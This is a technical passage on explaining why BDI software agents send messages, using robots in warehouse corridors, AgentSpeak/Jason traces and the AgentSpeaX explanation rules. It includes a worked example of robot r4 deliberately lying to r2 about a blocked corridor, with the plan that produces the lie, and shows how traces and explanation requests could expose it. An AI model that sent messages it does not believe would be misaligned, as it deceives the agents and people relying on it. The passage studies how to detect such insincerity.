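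An observer who checks only whether the sender kept its commitment to truth cannot distinguish r1's mistake from r4's lie, and misses a lie that happens to be true. This check may be enough for r2, which has made a pointless detour in either case and can hold the sender responsible. An engineer who has to prevent the next false warning needs to know more, because r1's mistake requires repairing r3, while the lie requires changing r4's goals. Broken promises are similarly ambiguous. In the board game Diplomacy, for example, a player who breaks a promise may have lied when making it or changed plans afterwards.

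### Beliefs that a message makes public

Gaudou, Herzig and Longin (2006), in *Grounding and the expression of belief*, took a position between these two camps. They kept belief and intention in the definitions of messages, but as states that the sender publicly expresses and may not have. Their logic has an operator G for what is publicly established, or "grounded", in a group. When the group has only one member, G stands for that agent's private belief. Wooldridge uses "grounded" in an unrelated sense, for knowledge tied to program states.

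When agent i informs agent j of φ in front of a group, three things become publicly established for that group. They are that i believes φ, that i intends j to believe φ, and that i thinks j does not believe φ yet. None of them has to be true of i in private. For r4's lie, the logic allows both of these formulas to hold at once:

```
G_{r2,r4} G_r4 blocked(c5)      // publicly, r4 believes that c5 is blocked
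G_r4 ¬blocked(c5)               // privately, r4 believes that c5 is clear
```

The public formula describes the state r4's message expresses, and the private one describes part of the state that produced it. r2 may suspect that r4 is lying, but it cannot deny that r4 has committed itself to the belief.

Gaudou and colleagues also make the preconditions public. An agent may not inform a group of φ if it has already expressed to that group that it does not believe φ. The group can check this without seeing any agent's program, provided every member perceives every message correctly, as the logic assumes.

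The rule applies separately to each audience. In their example, agent 0 privately thinks that agent 2 is smart, but tells agent 1 in confidence that agent 2 is not. Later, with agent 2 listening, agent 0 says the opposite. Each conversation is consistent on its own, but agent 1 heard both and has reason to think that agent 0 was insincere at least once, unless agent 0 changed its mind in between. An outside observer can look for the same kind of evidence by comparing what a sender tells different audiences.

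This logic is useful to an explainer because it always separates the belief a sender expresses from the belief the sender actually holds. But its account of the sender's purpose is as general as FIPA's and would be the same for r1 and r4.

Someone who prefers to define messages by mental states can reply to Singh by limiting the claim to agents whose internals can be inspected. If one company built all the robots in a warehouse, its engineers can open the data structure that holds r4's beliefs, and a verifier like the one by Dennis and colleagues can test it automatically. Singh accepts that mental concepts may be suitable for specifying how agents work, but objects to using them as the only basis for communication.

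The dispute is then largely about who has reliable access to the agent's beliefs. A customer who receives a copy of r4's belief base from the manufacturer is still in the position Singh describes, since the manufacturer could have edited the copy. The company's own engineers can read what r4 believed when it sent the message and establish whether the message was sincere. To find out which of those beliefs led r4 to send the message, they also need to know which plan r4 selected and which conditions it tested before sending it.

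## How an agent program sends a message and records its reasons

While an agent runs, its interpreter tracks the plan it has selected and the beliefs it tests. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2007) sets out exactly what an AgentSpeak interpreter does when an agent sends or receives a message, and its rules helped developers build Jason. The rules cover only AgentSpeak agents, whose beliefs are the entries in their belief bases. They therefore avoid the problem of attributing beliefs to programs in general, which Wooldridge, one of the co-authors, had raised earlier.

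### From r3's report to r1's warning

The interpreter works in cycles. In slightly simplified form, each cycle goes like this:

1. Process one message from the inbox.
2. Pick an event, such as a new belief or a new goal.
3. Find the plans that the event triggers, and keep those whose context conditions hold.
4. Select one of these plans and add it to the agent's intentions.
5. Pick an intention and carry out its next step.
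6. Remove any plan that has finished.

r1's story begins before the delivery, when r3's message `tell blocked(c3)` reaches its inbox. The interpreter first runs a test, written by the programmer, of whether r1 should accept this type of message from this sender. If r1 accepts it, the interpreter adds `blocked(c3)[r3]` to the belief base. The square brackets hold the source of the belief, which can also be `percept`, for something the agent perceived, or `self`, for a note it made itself. The new belief creates an event too, but r1 has no plan for that event, so the interpreter discards it. This is why r1 doesn't warn anyone as soon as it hears from r3.

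The goal of delivering p7 then creates another event. In cycle 1, the interpreter selects the delivery plan and fills in its variables, with p7 for P and c3 for C. The result is called an instantiated plan. Its first step is the goal `!warn(c3)`, so the interpreter turns that goal into a new event and pauses the delivery.

In cycle 2, the event triggers both warning plans, but only plan 2's context condition holds. The interpreter puts plan 2 on top of the delivery plan, because an intention in AgentSpeak is a stack of plans. As long as the warning plan is running, the goal it serves is directly below it in the stack. r1 writes the log entry in the same cycle. In cycle 3 it reaches the send step, and the interpreter places this in its outbox:

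```
<m2, r2, tell, blocked(c3)>
```

Here `m2` is the message's unique identifier. The network moves the message to r2's inbox and replaces the receiver's name with the sender's. If r2 accepts the message, it adds `blocked(c3)[r1]` to its belief base.

This entry can be read in two ways. If r2 has a plan with the context condition `blocked(C)`, the entry satisfies that condition just as if r2 had seen the blockage itself. But when Vieira and colleagues describe how two agents come to share a belief, they read such an entry as a belief about what the other agent believes, and they require a separate entry with the source `self` for the agent's own belief. Someone explaining what r2 does next therefore has to look at the plan that used the entry. A cautious programmer could write `blocked(C)[percept]` in the context condition, and then a message from r1 alone would not satisfy it.

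r2's entry also does not mention r3, because Vieira and colleagues left out nested sources ("r1 says that r3 says"). Unless the agents can ask each other for reasons, an engineer who wants to trace r2's belief back to r3 needs r1's records as well.

### Messages that wait for a reply

After sending a `tell`, r1 continues with its plan in the next cycle. An agent can also ask another agent whether it believes something (`askIf`), for all its beliefs that match a pattern (`askAll`), or for its plans for a certain event (`askHow`). After any of these questions, the interpreter suspends the intention that sent it, stores that intention with the message's identifier, and resumes it when a reply with the same identifier arrives. The agent's other intentions continue in the meantime. If r1 unexpectedly fails to send a warning, its list of suspended intentions may show that it is still waiting for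 an answer.

Suppose r1's programmer had made it check with r3 before warning r2:

```
+!warn(C) : blocked(C) & uses(r2, C)
    <- write_log(C);
       send(r3, askIf, blocked(C));
       send(r2, tell, blocked(C)).
```

r1 now waits for r3's answer, but it sends the warning whatever the answer is. The interpreter uses the reply to update the belief base, and this plan never looks there again. If r3 answers no, r1 even loses its belief that c3 is blocked, since r3 was the only source for it, and then warns r2 anyway. For the answer to matter, the programmer has to put a test, `?blocked(C)`, between the two messages. An observer who sees only the messages could easily assume that r1 warned r2 because of what r3 replied.

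An agent that receives an `askIf` needs no plan to answer it. If the agent accepts the question, its interpreter checks the belief base and replies with `tell` if the content is there and `untell` if it is not. So although r4 told r2 that c5 was blocked while believing it clear, r4 would have answered honestly, with `untell`, if r2 had asked whether c5 was blocked. r4's programmer could prevent this by making r4 reject r2's questions, but r2 would then get no reply.

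Two messages labelled `tell` can come from quite different agent states. A volunteered message comes from a plan, whereas an automatic reply requires only the question and the belief. An observer can recognise a reply because it has the same identifier as the question.

### Sending without believing

An automatic `tell` is sincere because the interpreter composes it from the belief base. For messages that a programmer writes into a plan, the interpreter follows this rule, put here in words:

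```
if    the next step of the intention is send(receiver, type, content)
and   type is not a question
then  put <new identifier, receiver, type, content> in the outbox
      remove the step from the intention
```

The rule does not mention the belief base, so nothing makes the sender believe the content. r4's lie can be a perfectly ordinary plan:

```
+!keep_clear(C) : not blocked(C) & uses(r2, C)
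    <- send(r2, tell, blocked(C)).
```

Here r4 can send the message only if it lacks the belief that the message expresses. By contrast, Labrou and Finin's definition of `tell` in KQML requires the sender to hold the belief. Vieira and colleagues took most of their performatives from KQML but focused on what happens in the receiver. They accept that a belief's source is only "an indication" of what the sender believed, unless something guarantees that agents are truthful. The entry `blocked(c5)[r4]` in r2's belief base thus records the belief that r4 expressed.

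A programmer who wants sincere messages can put the test `?blocked(C)` directly before the send step. This still leaves a small gap, because the test and the send step happen in separate cycles, and r1 could process a withdrawal from r3 in between.

### What a trace has to record

By the end of cycle 3, the interpreter has discarded most of the reasons for r1's warning. The warning plan has finished, so it comes off the stack, and the delivery plan moves on to the detour. The message leaves the outbox. r1's belief base has no record of the warning unless the programmer adds a step to record it. The program writes a log entry at time step 3, but it contains only what the programmer thought to include.

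To recover the reasons later, an engineer needs an execution trace. *The Secret Life of Traces* (Ancona, Daoui and colleagues) defines a trace as a series of pairs, each containing a state and a "changer", a step that changes the state. The changers are enough to check whether agents follow a protocol, but an explanation usually needs the states too, because an agent chooses a plan based on what it believes at the time. A companion paper, *AgentSpeaX* (Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues), requires a trace to record the agent's beliefs, its instantiated plans and the step it carried out at each point in time.

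For the corridor example, a trace could look like this:

| Time step | Cycle | What r1 did | Instantiated plan | Beliefs tested, with source | Alternative rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | earlier | accepted m1, `tell blocked(c3)`, from r3 | none | none | none |
| 1 | 1 | selected the delivery plan | `deliver(p7)`, with C = c3 | `route(p7, c3)[self]`, `blocked(c3)[r3]` | none |
| 2 | 2 | selected warning plan 2 | `warn(c3)`, as part of `deliver(p7)` | `blocked(c3)[r3]`, `uses(r2, c3)[self]` | warning plan 1, because r1 had no belief `sign_works(c3)` |
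| 3 | 2 | wrote the log entry | same | none | none |
| 4 | 3 | sent m2, `tell blocked(c3)`, to r2 | same | none | none |

The belief base holds the same three entries from time step 1 to time step 4, so the table lists only the ones that r1 tested. In general, a trace needs the whole belief base at each step. Leaving out any of these items leads to a particular kind of mistake:

| Missing from the trace | What can go wrong |
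|---|---|
| beliefs at each step | r3 later withdraws its report. An engineer who checks r1's current beliefs finds no blockage and takes an honest warning for a lie. |
| instantiated plan | r1 has two parcels to deliver through c3. Nobody can tell which delivery the warning belonged to. |
| alternatives considered | Nobody can say why r1 sent a message instead of using the sign. |
| message identifier | r1 warns r2 twice. Nobody can match r2's belief to one of the warnings, or tell an automatic reply from a volunteered report. |
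| source of each belief | The warning turns out to be false. The engineer does not know whether to check r1's sensors or r3. |

An engineer can sometimes work out afterwards which other plans the agent could have used, by testing the context conditions of all the plans in the library against the recorded beliefs. This works only if the library hasn't changed, and AgentSpeak agents can send each other new plans and tell each other to delete old ones while they are running. The engineer also has to know how the agent chooses when several plans are possible. Jason takes the first one in the program, but Vieira and colleagues' rules let the programmer supply a different method.

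### Getting the trace out of Jason

Jason is written in Java. Its `Agent` class makes the agent's decisions, and its `AgArch` class runs the reasoning cycle. Ancona and colleagues extended both classes to also log the agent's perceptions, events, available plans, intentions and choices. According to Winikoff and colleagues, a programmer only has to select the extended classes and can leave the agent's own code unchanged.

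Ancona and colleagues print the log of one cycle of a cleaning robot. Each line gives the time, the class and method that produced it, and a piece of information, such as a belief with its source. At the start of the cycle, the log lists the robot's beliefs, which place it at position (0,0). A few lines later, the robot perceives that it is at (1,0) and that there is garbage. The beliefs listed at the start are therefore outdated as an explanation for choices made later in the cycle. The times are given to the second and are the same on every line of the cycle, so a reader has to rely on the order of the lines.

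The log must also be converted into a form that an explanation program can use. Ancona and colleagues did this by hand for the cleaning robot, but they expect it to be easy to automate.

Winikoff and colleagues say that their method does not yet fully cover the conditions and effects of some actions, including sending messages. It also handles only some of the plans that a new belief triggers, and reports often come from such plans. In one of Vieira and colleagues' examples, a robot in a helicopter perceives that a fire is spreading south and immediately tells the commander. The robot's program contains no goal of keeping the commander informed, so a trace of this message will contain the belief and the plan but no goal that an explanation could cite.

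### One log for developers, designers and users

A complete trace is too long and technical for most readers. In *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents*, Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2025) turn logs into explanations in two stages. A program first rewrites the relevant events as a narrative, a series of plain sentences. When someone asks about one of these events, the answer consists of the earlier events in the narrative that are causally linked to it.

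They prefer logs that the platform records automatically to logs that a developer writes into the agent's program, since automatic ones always contain the same kinds of information. The narrative can be at any of three levels, each built from the one below. Applied to r1's warning, the levels might give these answers:

| Level | Intended reader | Why r1 sent the warning |
|---|---|---|
| implementation | developer | r1 executed `send(r2, tell, blocked(c3))` because it had selected the second plan for `+!warn(c3)`. |
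| design | software designer | r1 told r2 that c3 was blocked because it had the goal of warning others and believed that r2 used c3. |
| domain | user | The robot warned the other robot because a corridor on its delivery route was blocked. |

Yan and colleagues' prototype produces explanations of Jason agents at the implementation and design levels. Explanations at the domain level require knowledge that is not in the log, such as what the system's users want from it, which somebody has to supply separately.

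The quality of the answers depends largely on what counts as a causal link, which Yan and colleagues leave to be defined for each type of event. A later paper by Yan, Burattini and colleagues, *Exploiting the MAOP Approach for Multi-Level Explainability of Multi-Agent Systems*, shows why this definition matters. It extends the framework from single agents to whole systems, including the agents' shared environment and organisation. In its example, an agent auctions building jobs on behalf of Giacomo, who wants a house, and then sends company E a contract to lay the floors. If asked why the agent sent this message, the system would answer that the agent had perceived company E to be the current winner of the auction.

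This explains why the contract went to company E rather than another company. It leaves out the goal of getting the floors laid, and it does not explain why the agent sent the contract when it did, since company E may have been the current winner for some time before the auction closed. The equivalent answer for r1 would be that it believed r2 used c3. To include the parcel and the broken sign in the answer, a developer has to define causal links from the message back to the plan r1 selected, the plan it rejected and the goal both plans served.

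## Computing why a message was sent

Few agents would explain themselves if developers had to define the causal links for each one by hand. *Why Bad Coffee?* (Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2021) proposed a general definition of these links for BDI agents. Given a question of the form "why did you do X?" and a record of what the agent did, the paper's algorithm returns a set of explanatory factors, each of which is a belief, desire or preference that the explanation cites as a reason for the action.

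### Desires, beliefs and valuings

The psychologist Bertram Malle studied the reasons people give for what they do. Besides desires and beliefs, he identified valuings, which are likes and dislikes directed at an action or its outcome, such as liking snow. BDI agents already have beliefs and goals, so Winikoff and colleagues only had to add valuings, which they modeled as preferences for one applicable plan over another.

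In one example, Jo, an academic visiting another university, wants coffee. The kitchen has free but bad coffee, and its machine needs a staff card. He can use the good machine in his colleague Ann's office if she is in. If he has money, he can buy very good coffee at a shop a few buildings away. The model represents this as a goal-plan tree. The goal of getting coffee branches into the three options, each with its condition, and each option branches into steps, such as going to the shop, paying and getting the coffee.

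Suppose Jo goes to the shop while Ann is out. The explanation cites that he had money, which allowed him to choose the shop, that Ann was not there, which ruled out the office, and that he prefers the shop's coffee to the kitchen's. If Ann had been in, the explanation would also have cited his preference for the shop over the office, in place of the belief about Ann.

The 2021 algorithm can also report that an agent did one thing so that it could do another later. This applies when the first action produces a condition that the second needs, as when Jo goes to the kitchen because he has to be there to get its coffee. If a robot asks a caretaker to unlock a door and then drives through it, the explanation could connect the request to the drive, much as Cohen and Perrault's plans did. Someone would first have to record "the door is unlocked" as the effect of the request, although this effect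 depends on the caretaker. r1's warning does not qualify for this kind of explanation, because r1 can take its detour whether or not r2 knows about the blockage.

Finally, the algorithm reports failed attempts. If r1 had tried to light the sign and failed, that attempt would be part of the explanation for the message.

In the same form, r1's program looks like this, with conditions in square brackets:

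```
deliver(p7)
└─ delivery plan  [route(p7, c3) & blocked(c3)]
   ├─ warn(c3)
   │  ├─ warning plan 1  [blocked(c3) & sign_works(c3)]
   │  │  └─ light_sign(c3)
   │  └─ warning plan 2  [blocked(c3) & uses(r2, c3)]
   │     ├─ write_log(c3)
   │     └─ send(r2, tell, blocked(c3))
   └─ detour(p7, c3)
```

### The factor rules of AgentSpeaX

The 2021 model does not represent time, which causes problems when an agent repeats an action or a plan calls itself. AgentSpeaX, the framework that Winikoff and colleagues built for AgentSpeak agents, instead works from an execution trace and attaches a time to every factor. It also lets agents request and send explanations with the message types AskWhy and TellWhy.

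A question names a step x and the time t when the agent is presumed to have carried it out. If the trace has no such step at that time, the explainer answers that the agent did not do it. Otherwise it applies the following rules, paraphrased in words. D stands for a desire, B for a belief and V for a valuing. P is a plan that contains x, either directly or through a subgoal, and s is the time when the agent selected P.

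```
Goal           the agent selected P to achieve G
               =>  D:(G, s)

Context        P has context condition C, and C held at s
               =>  B:(C, s)

Precondition   x has precondition C, C held at t, and C' is
               the part of C that earlier steps did not ensure
               =>  B:(C', t)

Alternative    plan Q serves the same goal as P, but its
               context condition C did not hold at s
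               =>  B:(not C, s)

Preference     Q's context condition did hold at s, but the
               agent preferred P
               =>  V:(Q < P, s)
```

The goal rule works upwards through the program. r1's message is a step in the second warning plan, which serves the goal `warn(c3)`. That goal is a step in the delivery plan, which serves `deliver(p7)`, so both goals count as reasons. The 2021 algorithm would leave out any goal that the agent could achieve in several ways and cite the chosen option instead, because "I wanted office coffee" is more informative than "I wanted coffee".

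The context rule gives the beliefs that allowed the agent to select each of these plans. These are the beliefs the agent held when it selected the plan, which can be long before the step in question.

Each precondition belongs to a single step of a plan. A robot has to be at a shelf to pick up a parcel, but the explanation needs to mention this only if no earlier step took the robot there. The explainer therefore removes the preconditions that earlier steps ensured and cites the rest. The published procedure for this can go wrong when a precondition contains "or". Suppose a step needs either the radio to be on or the network to be up, and an earlier step turned on the radio. The procedure removes the radio condition and returns the network condition. The explanation would then cite a belief that the network was up, which the agent may never have had.

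The general alternative rule covers every plan for the same goal whose condition failed. Jason takes the first plan it can use, so its version of the rule covers only those that come before the chosen plan in the program. If r1's programmer had put the message before the sign, r1 would never have checked whether the sign worked, and the broken sign would not be a reason for the message.

For the preference rule, AgentSpeaX does not specify where a preference comes from, which could be the order of the plans or a priority set by the designer. In the Jason version, the explainer produces a valuing only if someone has supplied preference information separately. If the sign had worked, r1 would have lit it, because that plan comes first. Without that information, an engineer who then asked why r1 had not sent a message would learn that r1 believed the sign worked, but not why the program puts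 the sign first.

### The explanation of r1's warning

Applying these rules to a message goes beyond what Winikoff and colleagues published, because they leave a full treatment of Jason's send action to future work. The simplest extension is to treat sending as an ordinary plan step that has no preconditions of its own. For r1's message at step 4, the rules then give five factors:

| Factor | Rule | In words |
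|---|---|---|
| `D:(deliver(p7), 1)` | goal | r1 wanted to deliver p7 |
| `D:(warn(c3), 2)` | goal | r1 wanted to warn others about c3 |
| `B:(route(p7, c3) & blocked(c3), 1)` | context | r1 believed that p7's route used c3 and that c3 was blocked |
| `B:(blocked(c3) & uses(r2, c3), 2)` | context | r1 believed that c3 was blocked and that r2 used it |
| `B:(not (blocked(c3) & sign_works(c3)), 2)` | alternative | the condition for using the sign did not hold |

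The precondition rule gives nothing because the send step has no preconditions. The preference rule also gives nothing because r1 could use only one of the warning plans.

The last factor negates the whole condition of the sign plan. Since r1 did believe that c3 was blocked, the part that failed must be `sign_works(c3)`. "Not" here means only that r1 could not find the belief. The factor would be the same if a technician had repaired the sign that morning without telling r1. An accurate English version is therefore "I had no belief that the sign worked" rather than "I believed that the sign was broken".

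With the five factors, an engineer can connect the warning to the parcel and see why r1 sent it to r2 and did not use the sign. FIPA's definition of `inform` supported none of these conclusions. The factors do not fully explain the timing. r1 sent the message at step 4 rather than step 3 because the plan puts the log entry first, and the order of steps in a plan is not a belief, a desire or a preference.

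### Why tell r2 rather than light the sign?

People often want to know why an agent did one thing rather than another. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, extended the 2021 algorithm to such questions. A contrastive explanation is an answer limited to the factors that separate what the agent did from the alternative, which he calls the foil. The algorithm finds the point in the goal-plan tree where the paths to the action and the foil part, and then filters the full explanation:

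- It drops any goal that lies above both the action and the foil, along with that goal's conditions.
- It keeps the preconditions of the action itself but drops those of earlier actions. Winikoff's reasoning is that someone who asks about an action probably found nothing odd in what came before it.
- It keeps failed conditions and valuings from the choice where the paths part, and from any later choice on the way to the action. If the agent tries its options in a fixed order, the algorithm also drops the failed conditions of options that come before the foil.

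In the coffee example, suppose Ann is out, a colleague's card is available and Jo has money. Jo gets his own staff card to use the kitchen machine. The full explanation for this has six factors. Only two of them explain why he got his own card instead of borrowing a colleague's: he had his own card, and he preferred to use it.

For r1, the paths to the message and to the sign part at `warn(c3)`:

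| Factor | Kept? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| r1 wanted to deliver p7 | no | lighting the sign would have served this goal too |
| r1 wanted to warn others about c3 | no | lighting the sign would have served this goal too |
| p7's route uses c3, and c3 is blocked | no | the delivery plan contains both options |
| c3 is blocked, and r2 uses it | yes | only the message plan has this condition |
| the condition for using the sign did not hold | yes | it ruled out the foil |

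The answer is that r1 believed that c3 was blocked and that r2 used c3, but had no belief that the sign worked. A person would probably leave out the blockage, since both warning plans require it. The algorithm includes the blockage because it treats each plan's condition as a unit.

This question raises a difficulty likely to be common with messages. Winikoff defines a valid foil as something the agent did not do but could have done in place of the action. To test for this, he requires both the action and the foil to be possible first steps of the competing options. r1's message is the second step of its plan, after the log entry, so lighting the sign is a valid foil for writing the log entry but not for sending the message. The filter still works if the engineer names the sign. If the engineer asks only "why did you tell r2?" without naming an alternative, the algorithm collects all valid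 foils and combines the answers. r1's message has no valid foils, so the combined answer is empty, even though the message is the first visible evidence to anyone outside r1 that it chose this plan.

The foil also has to be in the program. r1 has no plan for staying silent about a blocked route, sending the warning to r5, or advising r2 to use c4. If someone asks why r1 didn't do one of these things, the algorithm has nothing in r1's goal-plan tree to compare with the message.

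Where the method applies, it can shorten explanations considerably. Winikoff generated 1,000 random goal-plan trees with at least 20 nodes each and compared the full explanation of every action with the contrastive explanation for each of its valid foils. When the full explanation had more than ten factors, the median length of the contrastive one stayed roughly constant as the full one grew. He also tested the explanations on people, with mixed results.

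### A belief that disappears before the message

Suppose r3 withdraws its report at step 3, just after r1 has written the log entry:

| Step | What happens | Does r1 believe that c3 is blocked? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | r1 selects the second warning plan | yes |
| 3 | r1 writes the log entry | yes |
| 3 | r3 withdraws its report, and r1 deletes the belief | no |
| 4 | r1 sends r2 `tell blocked(c3)` | no |

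The computed explanation is the same as before. Its beliefs are labelled with times 1 and 2, and r1 did have them at those times. The explanation is also faithful, meaning that it cites what produced the behaviour. r1 sent the warning because it had believed, at step 2, that c3 was blocked. But at step 4 r1 expressed a belief that it no longer had, and none of the five factors would show an engineer this. In an English version without the times, "because I believed that c3 was blocked" would sound like proof that the message was sincere.

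Declaring a precondition for the send step would not help much. Suppose a developer specifies that a `tell` requires the sender to believe its content. When nothing goes wrong, the precondition rule adds a sixth factor, the belief at step 4 that c3 is blocked. When r3 withdraws its report, the sender no longer holds that belief at step 4, so the rule does not apply and the explainer returns the usual five factors, and an engineer would have to notice that the sixth was missing.

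Testing `?blocked(c3)` directly before the send step would stop the message in this case, but the explanations of messages that are sent still wouldn't include the belief. AgentSpeaX treats a test as a separate step whose precondition is the tested condition, so the belief at that moment explains only the test.

A more direct remedy is to compare the message's content with the beliefs that the trace records for step 4, and to report any mismatch separately. To find the cause of a mismatch, the engineer could use a search like the one Davies and Esfandiari designed for contrastive questions in *Ex-Plan*. Their program finds the plan behind the agent's action and a plan that would have led to the foil. It then lists the conditions that only the foil's plan requires, and searches backwards through the trace for the last event that made each one false.

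In Davies and Esfandiari's main example, a household robot orders beer instead of getting one from the fridge. Winikoff's method would give as the reason that the robot did not believe there was beer in the fridge. Ex-Plan returns the event in which the robot stopped believing there was beer there, so the user also learns when that happened. Davies and Esfandiari tried their program on three small agents in their own simulator, with one question for each.

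As it stands, Ex-Plan would not find r3's withdrawal, because its search starts at the point where the agent selected its plan. r1 selected its plan at step 2, before the withdrawal. The same search would find the withdrawal if it started at step 4 and used the content of the message as the condition. The broken sign poses a different problem, because r1 never believed that the sign worked, so the trace has no event in which it lost that belief.

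### What r2 already knows

FIPA's definition of `inform` requires that the sender does not believe the receiver already has a view on the content. None of the five factors concerns what r2 knows, because no plan in r1's program checks it. The consequences become clear if r2 has told r1 about the blockage a minute earlier, and r1 has recorded this in its belief base:

| | r2 has said nothing about c3 | r2 has already told r1 that c3 is blocked |
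|---|---|---|
| What r1 does | sends the warning | sends the warning |
| Computed factors | the five above | the same five |
| Explanation from FIPA's definition | r1 did not think that r2 had a view: true, but r1 never checked | r1 did not think that r2 had a view: false |

The computed explanation is right about what produced the message in both cases. The explanation from the definition is wrong in the second case, because r1 broke the standard. But the computed factors don't help an engineer find out why r2 keeps receiving redundant warnings, because the cause is a check missing from the program.

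If a developer entered FIPA's condition in the explainer as a precondition of sending, the explanation would look more complete but would cite something r1 never considered. AgentSpeaX avoids this by counting a condition as a precondition only if the trace shows that the agent checked it. The better solution is to change r1. If the programmer adds `not blocked(C)[r2]` to the context condition of the second warning plan, and another plan for when r2 already knows, r1 stops sending redundant warnings. The context rule then automatically includes the new condition in the explanation of any warning r1 does send.

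The factors also leave out the purpose FIPA gives every `inform`, which is to get the receiver to believe the content. r1 has a goal named `warn(c3)`, and a human reader understands what warning is for, but in the program `warn` is only a label that connects one plan to another. If the programmer had named the goal `g17`, the robot would behave the same way, but the explanation would be nearly useless.

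### One cleaning robot

There is little evidence that the AgentSpeaX rules work in practice. Winikoff and colleagues wrote the explainer in the programming language Prolog and demonstrated it on only one program, the cleaning robot, after translating its trace by hand. The robot checks locations one by one, picks up any garbage and carries it to a bin. When they asked why it had picked up garbage at time 2, the printed part of the answer had eight factors. Five were desires, named after plans with labels such as `ensure_pick_rec`. The other three were that there was no garbage at time 1, that there was garbage at time 2, and that the plan for a clean location did not apply at time 2.

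This answer shows why factors need times, since it would be contradictory without them. The belief from time 1 appears because the robot's plan for checking locations calls itself, so the robot found garbage while carrying out a plan it had selected when it saw none. But the answer is long for a simple action, and a user would need someone to translate it.

The explainer assumes that each step occurs in only one selected plan, but messages can break this assumption. If r1 has to deliver both p7 and p8 through c3, the step `send(r2, tell, blocked(c3))` can occur once for each parcel. Someone then has to label the two occurrences differently, or the explanation of one warning may include the reasons for the other.

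When a new belief triggers a plan, as with the helicopter robot's fire report, the explainer would also have to trace that belief back to its cause. For example, if r1 warned r2 as soon as it learned of the blockage, the reason for the message would be the arrival of r3's report. Winikoff and colleagues leave this tracing for later.

### Several goals at once

Robots usually have more than one goal. In *Explaining Agent Intentions*, Montese (2026) observes that current methods for explaining an agent's purpose from its behaviour either assume that it has a single goal or pick the most probable of several. Her example is a self-driving car that brakes hard when another vehicle cuts in during a lane change. Until then, the car could both change lanes and stay safe. A good explanation of the braking has to mention both intentions and that safety took priority when they conflicted.

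Montese works with agents whose programs an observer cannot read. She starts from a method that uses many observations to estimate how likely an agent is to achieve a given desire from its current situation. The method treats this probability as the strength of the agent's intention. A high value can mean that the agent is trying to achieve the desire, or only that the situation makes success likely. She is working on a way to distinguish these two cases, and then plans to map which intentions help, hinder or do not affect each other.

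An engineer can read r1's intentions from its trace, but the AgentSpeaX rules do not cover how r1 divided its time between them. The preferences in those rules are between plans for the same goal, while the interpreter also chooses which intention to work on in each cycle. If r1 was looking for a charging station as well as delivering p7, it might have spent several cycles on the search before sending the warning. r2 could have driven into c3 in the meantime, and none of the factors would explain the delay.

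A message can also serve two goals. Suppose r1 warns r2 while delivering p7, records that it has done so, and therefore skips the warning when it delivers p8. The warning was useful for both deliveries, but the computed explanation would mention only p7.

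## Agents that ask each other for reasons

The computed explanation of r1's warning includes the belief that c3 was blocked, but not how r1 came to believe it. That belief came from r3, whose reasons for reporting a blockage are in its own trace. An engineer with access to both robots can read both traces. Another robot, or an engineer who works for only one of the owners, has to ask for the missing reasons.

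### Following a belief back to its source

Suppose r3 was patrolling the corridors when its camera showed crates in c3, and it reported this to r1. Since each robot records where its beliefs came from, an engineer can start at r2 and work backwards:

```
r2   blocked(c3)[r1]         from message m2
r1   blocked(c3)[r3]         from message m1
r3   blocked(c3)[percept]    from r3's camera
```

Here the search ends with an observation, but it can also break off earlier:

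| Obstacle | What the engineer finds |
|---|---|
| r3 keeps no trace | r1's trace shows what r3 reported and when it arrived, but not why r3 sent it |
| r3 belongs to another company, which refuses access | the same |
| r3 heard about the crates from r5 but stored the blockage as a note of its own | the source is `self`, so r3 looks like the origin of the claim |
| the robots cite each other | every belief has a source, but following the sources leads back to the start |

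A circle like this can preserve a false belief. Suppose r3 tells r1 about the blockage, r1 tells r5, and r5 tells r3. Then somebody clears the corridor. r3's camera shows that c3 is empty, so r3 deletes `percept` from the belief's sources, but it keeps the belief because r5 is still listed. r5 relies on r1, and r1 relies on r3. All three robots still believe that c3 is blocked, although none of them has current evidence for it. Their belief bases show only the circle, but their traces also show the order of the messages, so an engineer can follow the messages back to r3's original observation and see that r3 later found the corridor empty.

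### AskWhy and TellWhy

With AskWhy and TellWhy, Winikoff and colleagues let AgentSpeak agents ask for reasons themselves. An AskWhy message contains a step, the time at which the receiver is supposed to have carried it out, and optionally a foil. If sending counts as an ordinary step, r1 could ask r3 about its report like this:

```
<m3, r3, AskWhy, (send(r1, tell, blocked(c3)), 7, none)>
```

r3 looks for this step in its own trace, computes the factors and replies under the same identifier:

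```
<m3, r1, TellWhy, { D:(patrol(c3), 6), B:(blocked(c3), 6) }>
```

r3 sent the report because it had the goal of patrolling c3 and believed that c3 was blocked.

As with other questions in AgentSpeak, the interpreter suspends the intention that asked until the reply arrives, then resumes it and puts the factors in temporary storage. The factors do not become beliefs, and Winikoff and colleagues let the programmer decide what the agent does with them. As with `askIf`, the reply affects r1's warning only if the plan inspects it. If r1 asked within its warning plan and r3 never replied, r2 would get no warning, so it would be safer for r1 to ask in a separate intention.

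These messages are not yet enough to trace a belief from robot to robot. The time in the question is a step in r3's own count, and r1 knows when the report arrived but not at which step r3 sent it. If r1 gives the wrong time, r3 returns an empty set, the same answer it would give if it had never sent the report. The factors also have no field for the source of a belief. If r2 asks r1 about the warning, it learns that r1 believed c3 was blocked, but not that this belief came from r3. r2 cannot use AskWhy to find out, because AskWhy is for questions about steps in a plan, and r1 acquired this belief from a message.

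Beaumont, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering Inter-Agent Explainability in BDI Agents*, surveyed earlier work on explaining BDI agents and found that most of it dealt with explanations for people. They divide explanation between agents into five tasks: requesting an explanation, collecting the material for it, storing that material, generating the explanation and communicating it. For storage, they propose giving every important element of an agent's running state an identifier that programs can refer to. If these identifiers covered messages, r1 could ask about m1 without knowing r3's step count.

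Beaumont and colleagues propose a uniform format for communicating explanations that machines can understand. r1 would need something like this to use r3's reply, since `patrol(c3)` is a label from r3's program and r1 has no information about its meaning. They also want developers to be able to add explanatory material by hand to what the platform collects automatically. They had not yet implemented these mechanisms when they presented the survey in May 2025. They expect agents to use such explanations to justify departing from a norm, for example, or to decide how far to trust each other.

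### Whether to believe the reply

By definition, a TellWhy reply contains all the relevant factors and no others. If r4 followed this definition, r2 could expose its lie about c5 simply by asking why r4 had sent the message. The reply would be:

```
D:(keep_clear(c5), 3)
B:(not blocked(c5) & uses(r2, c5), 3)
```

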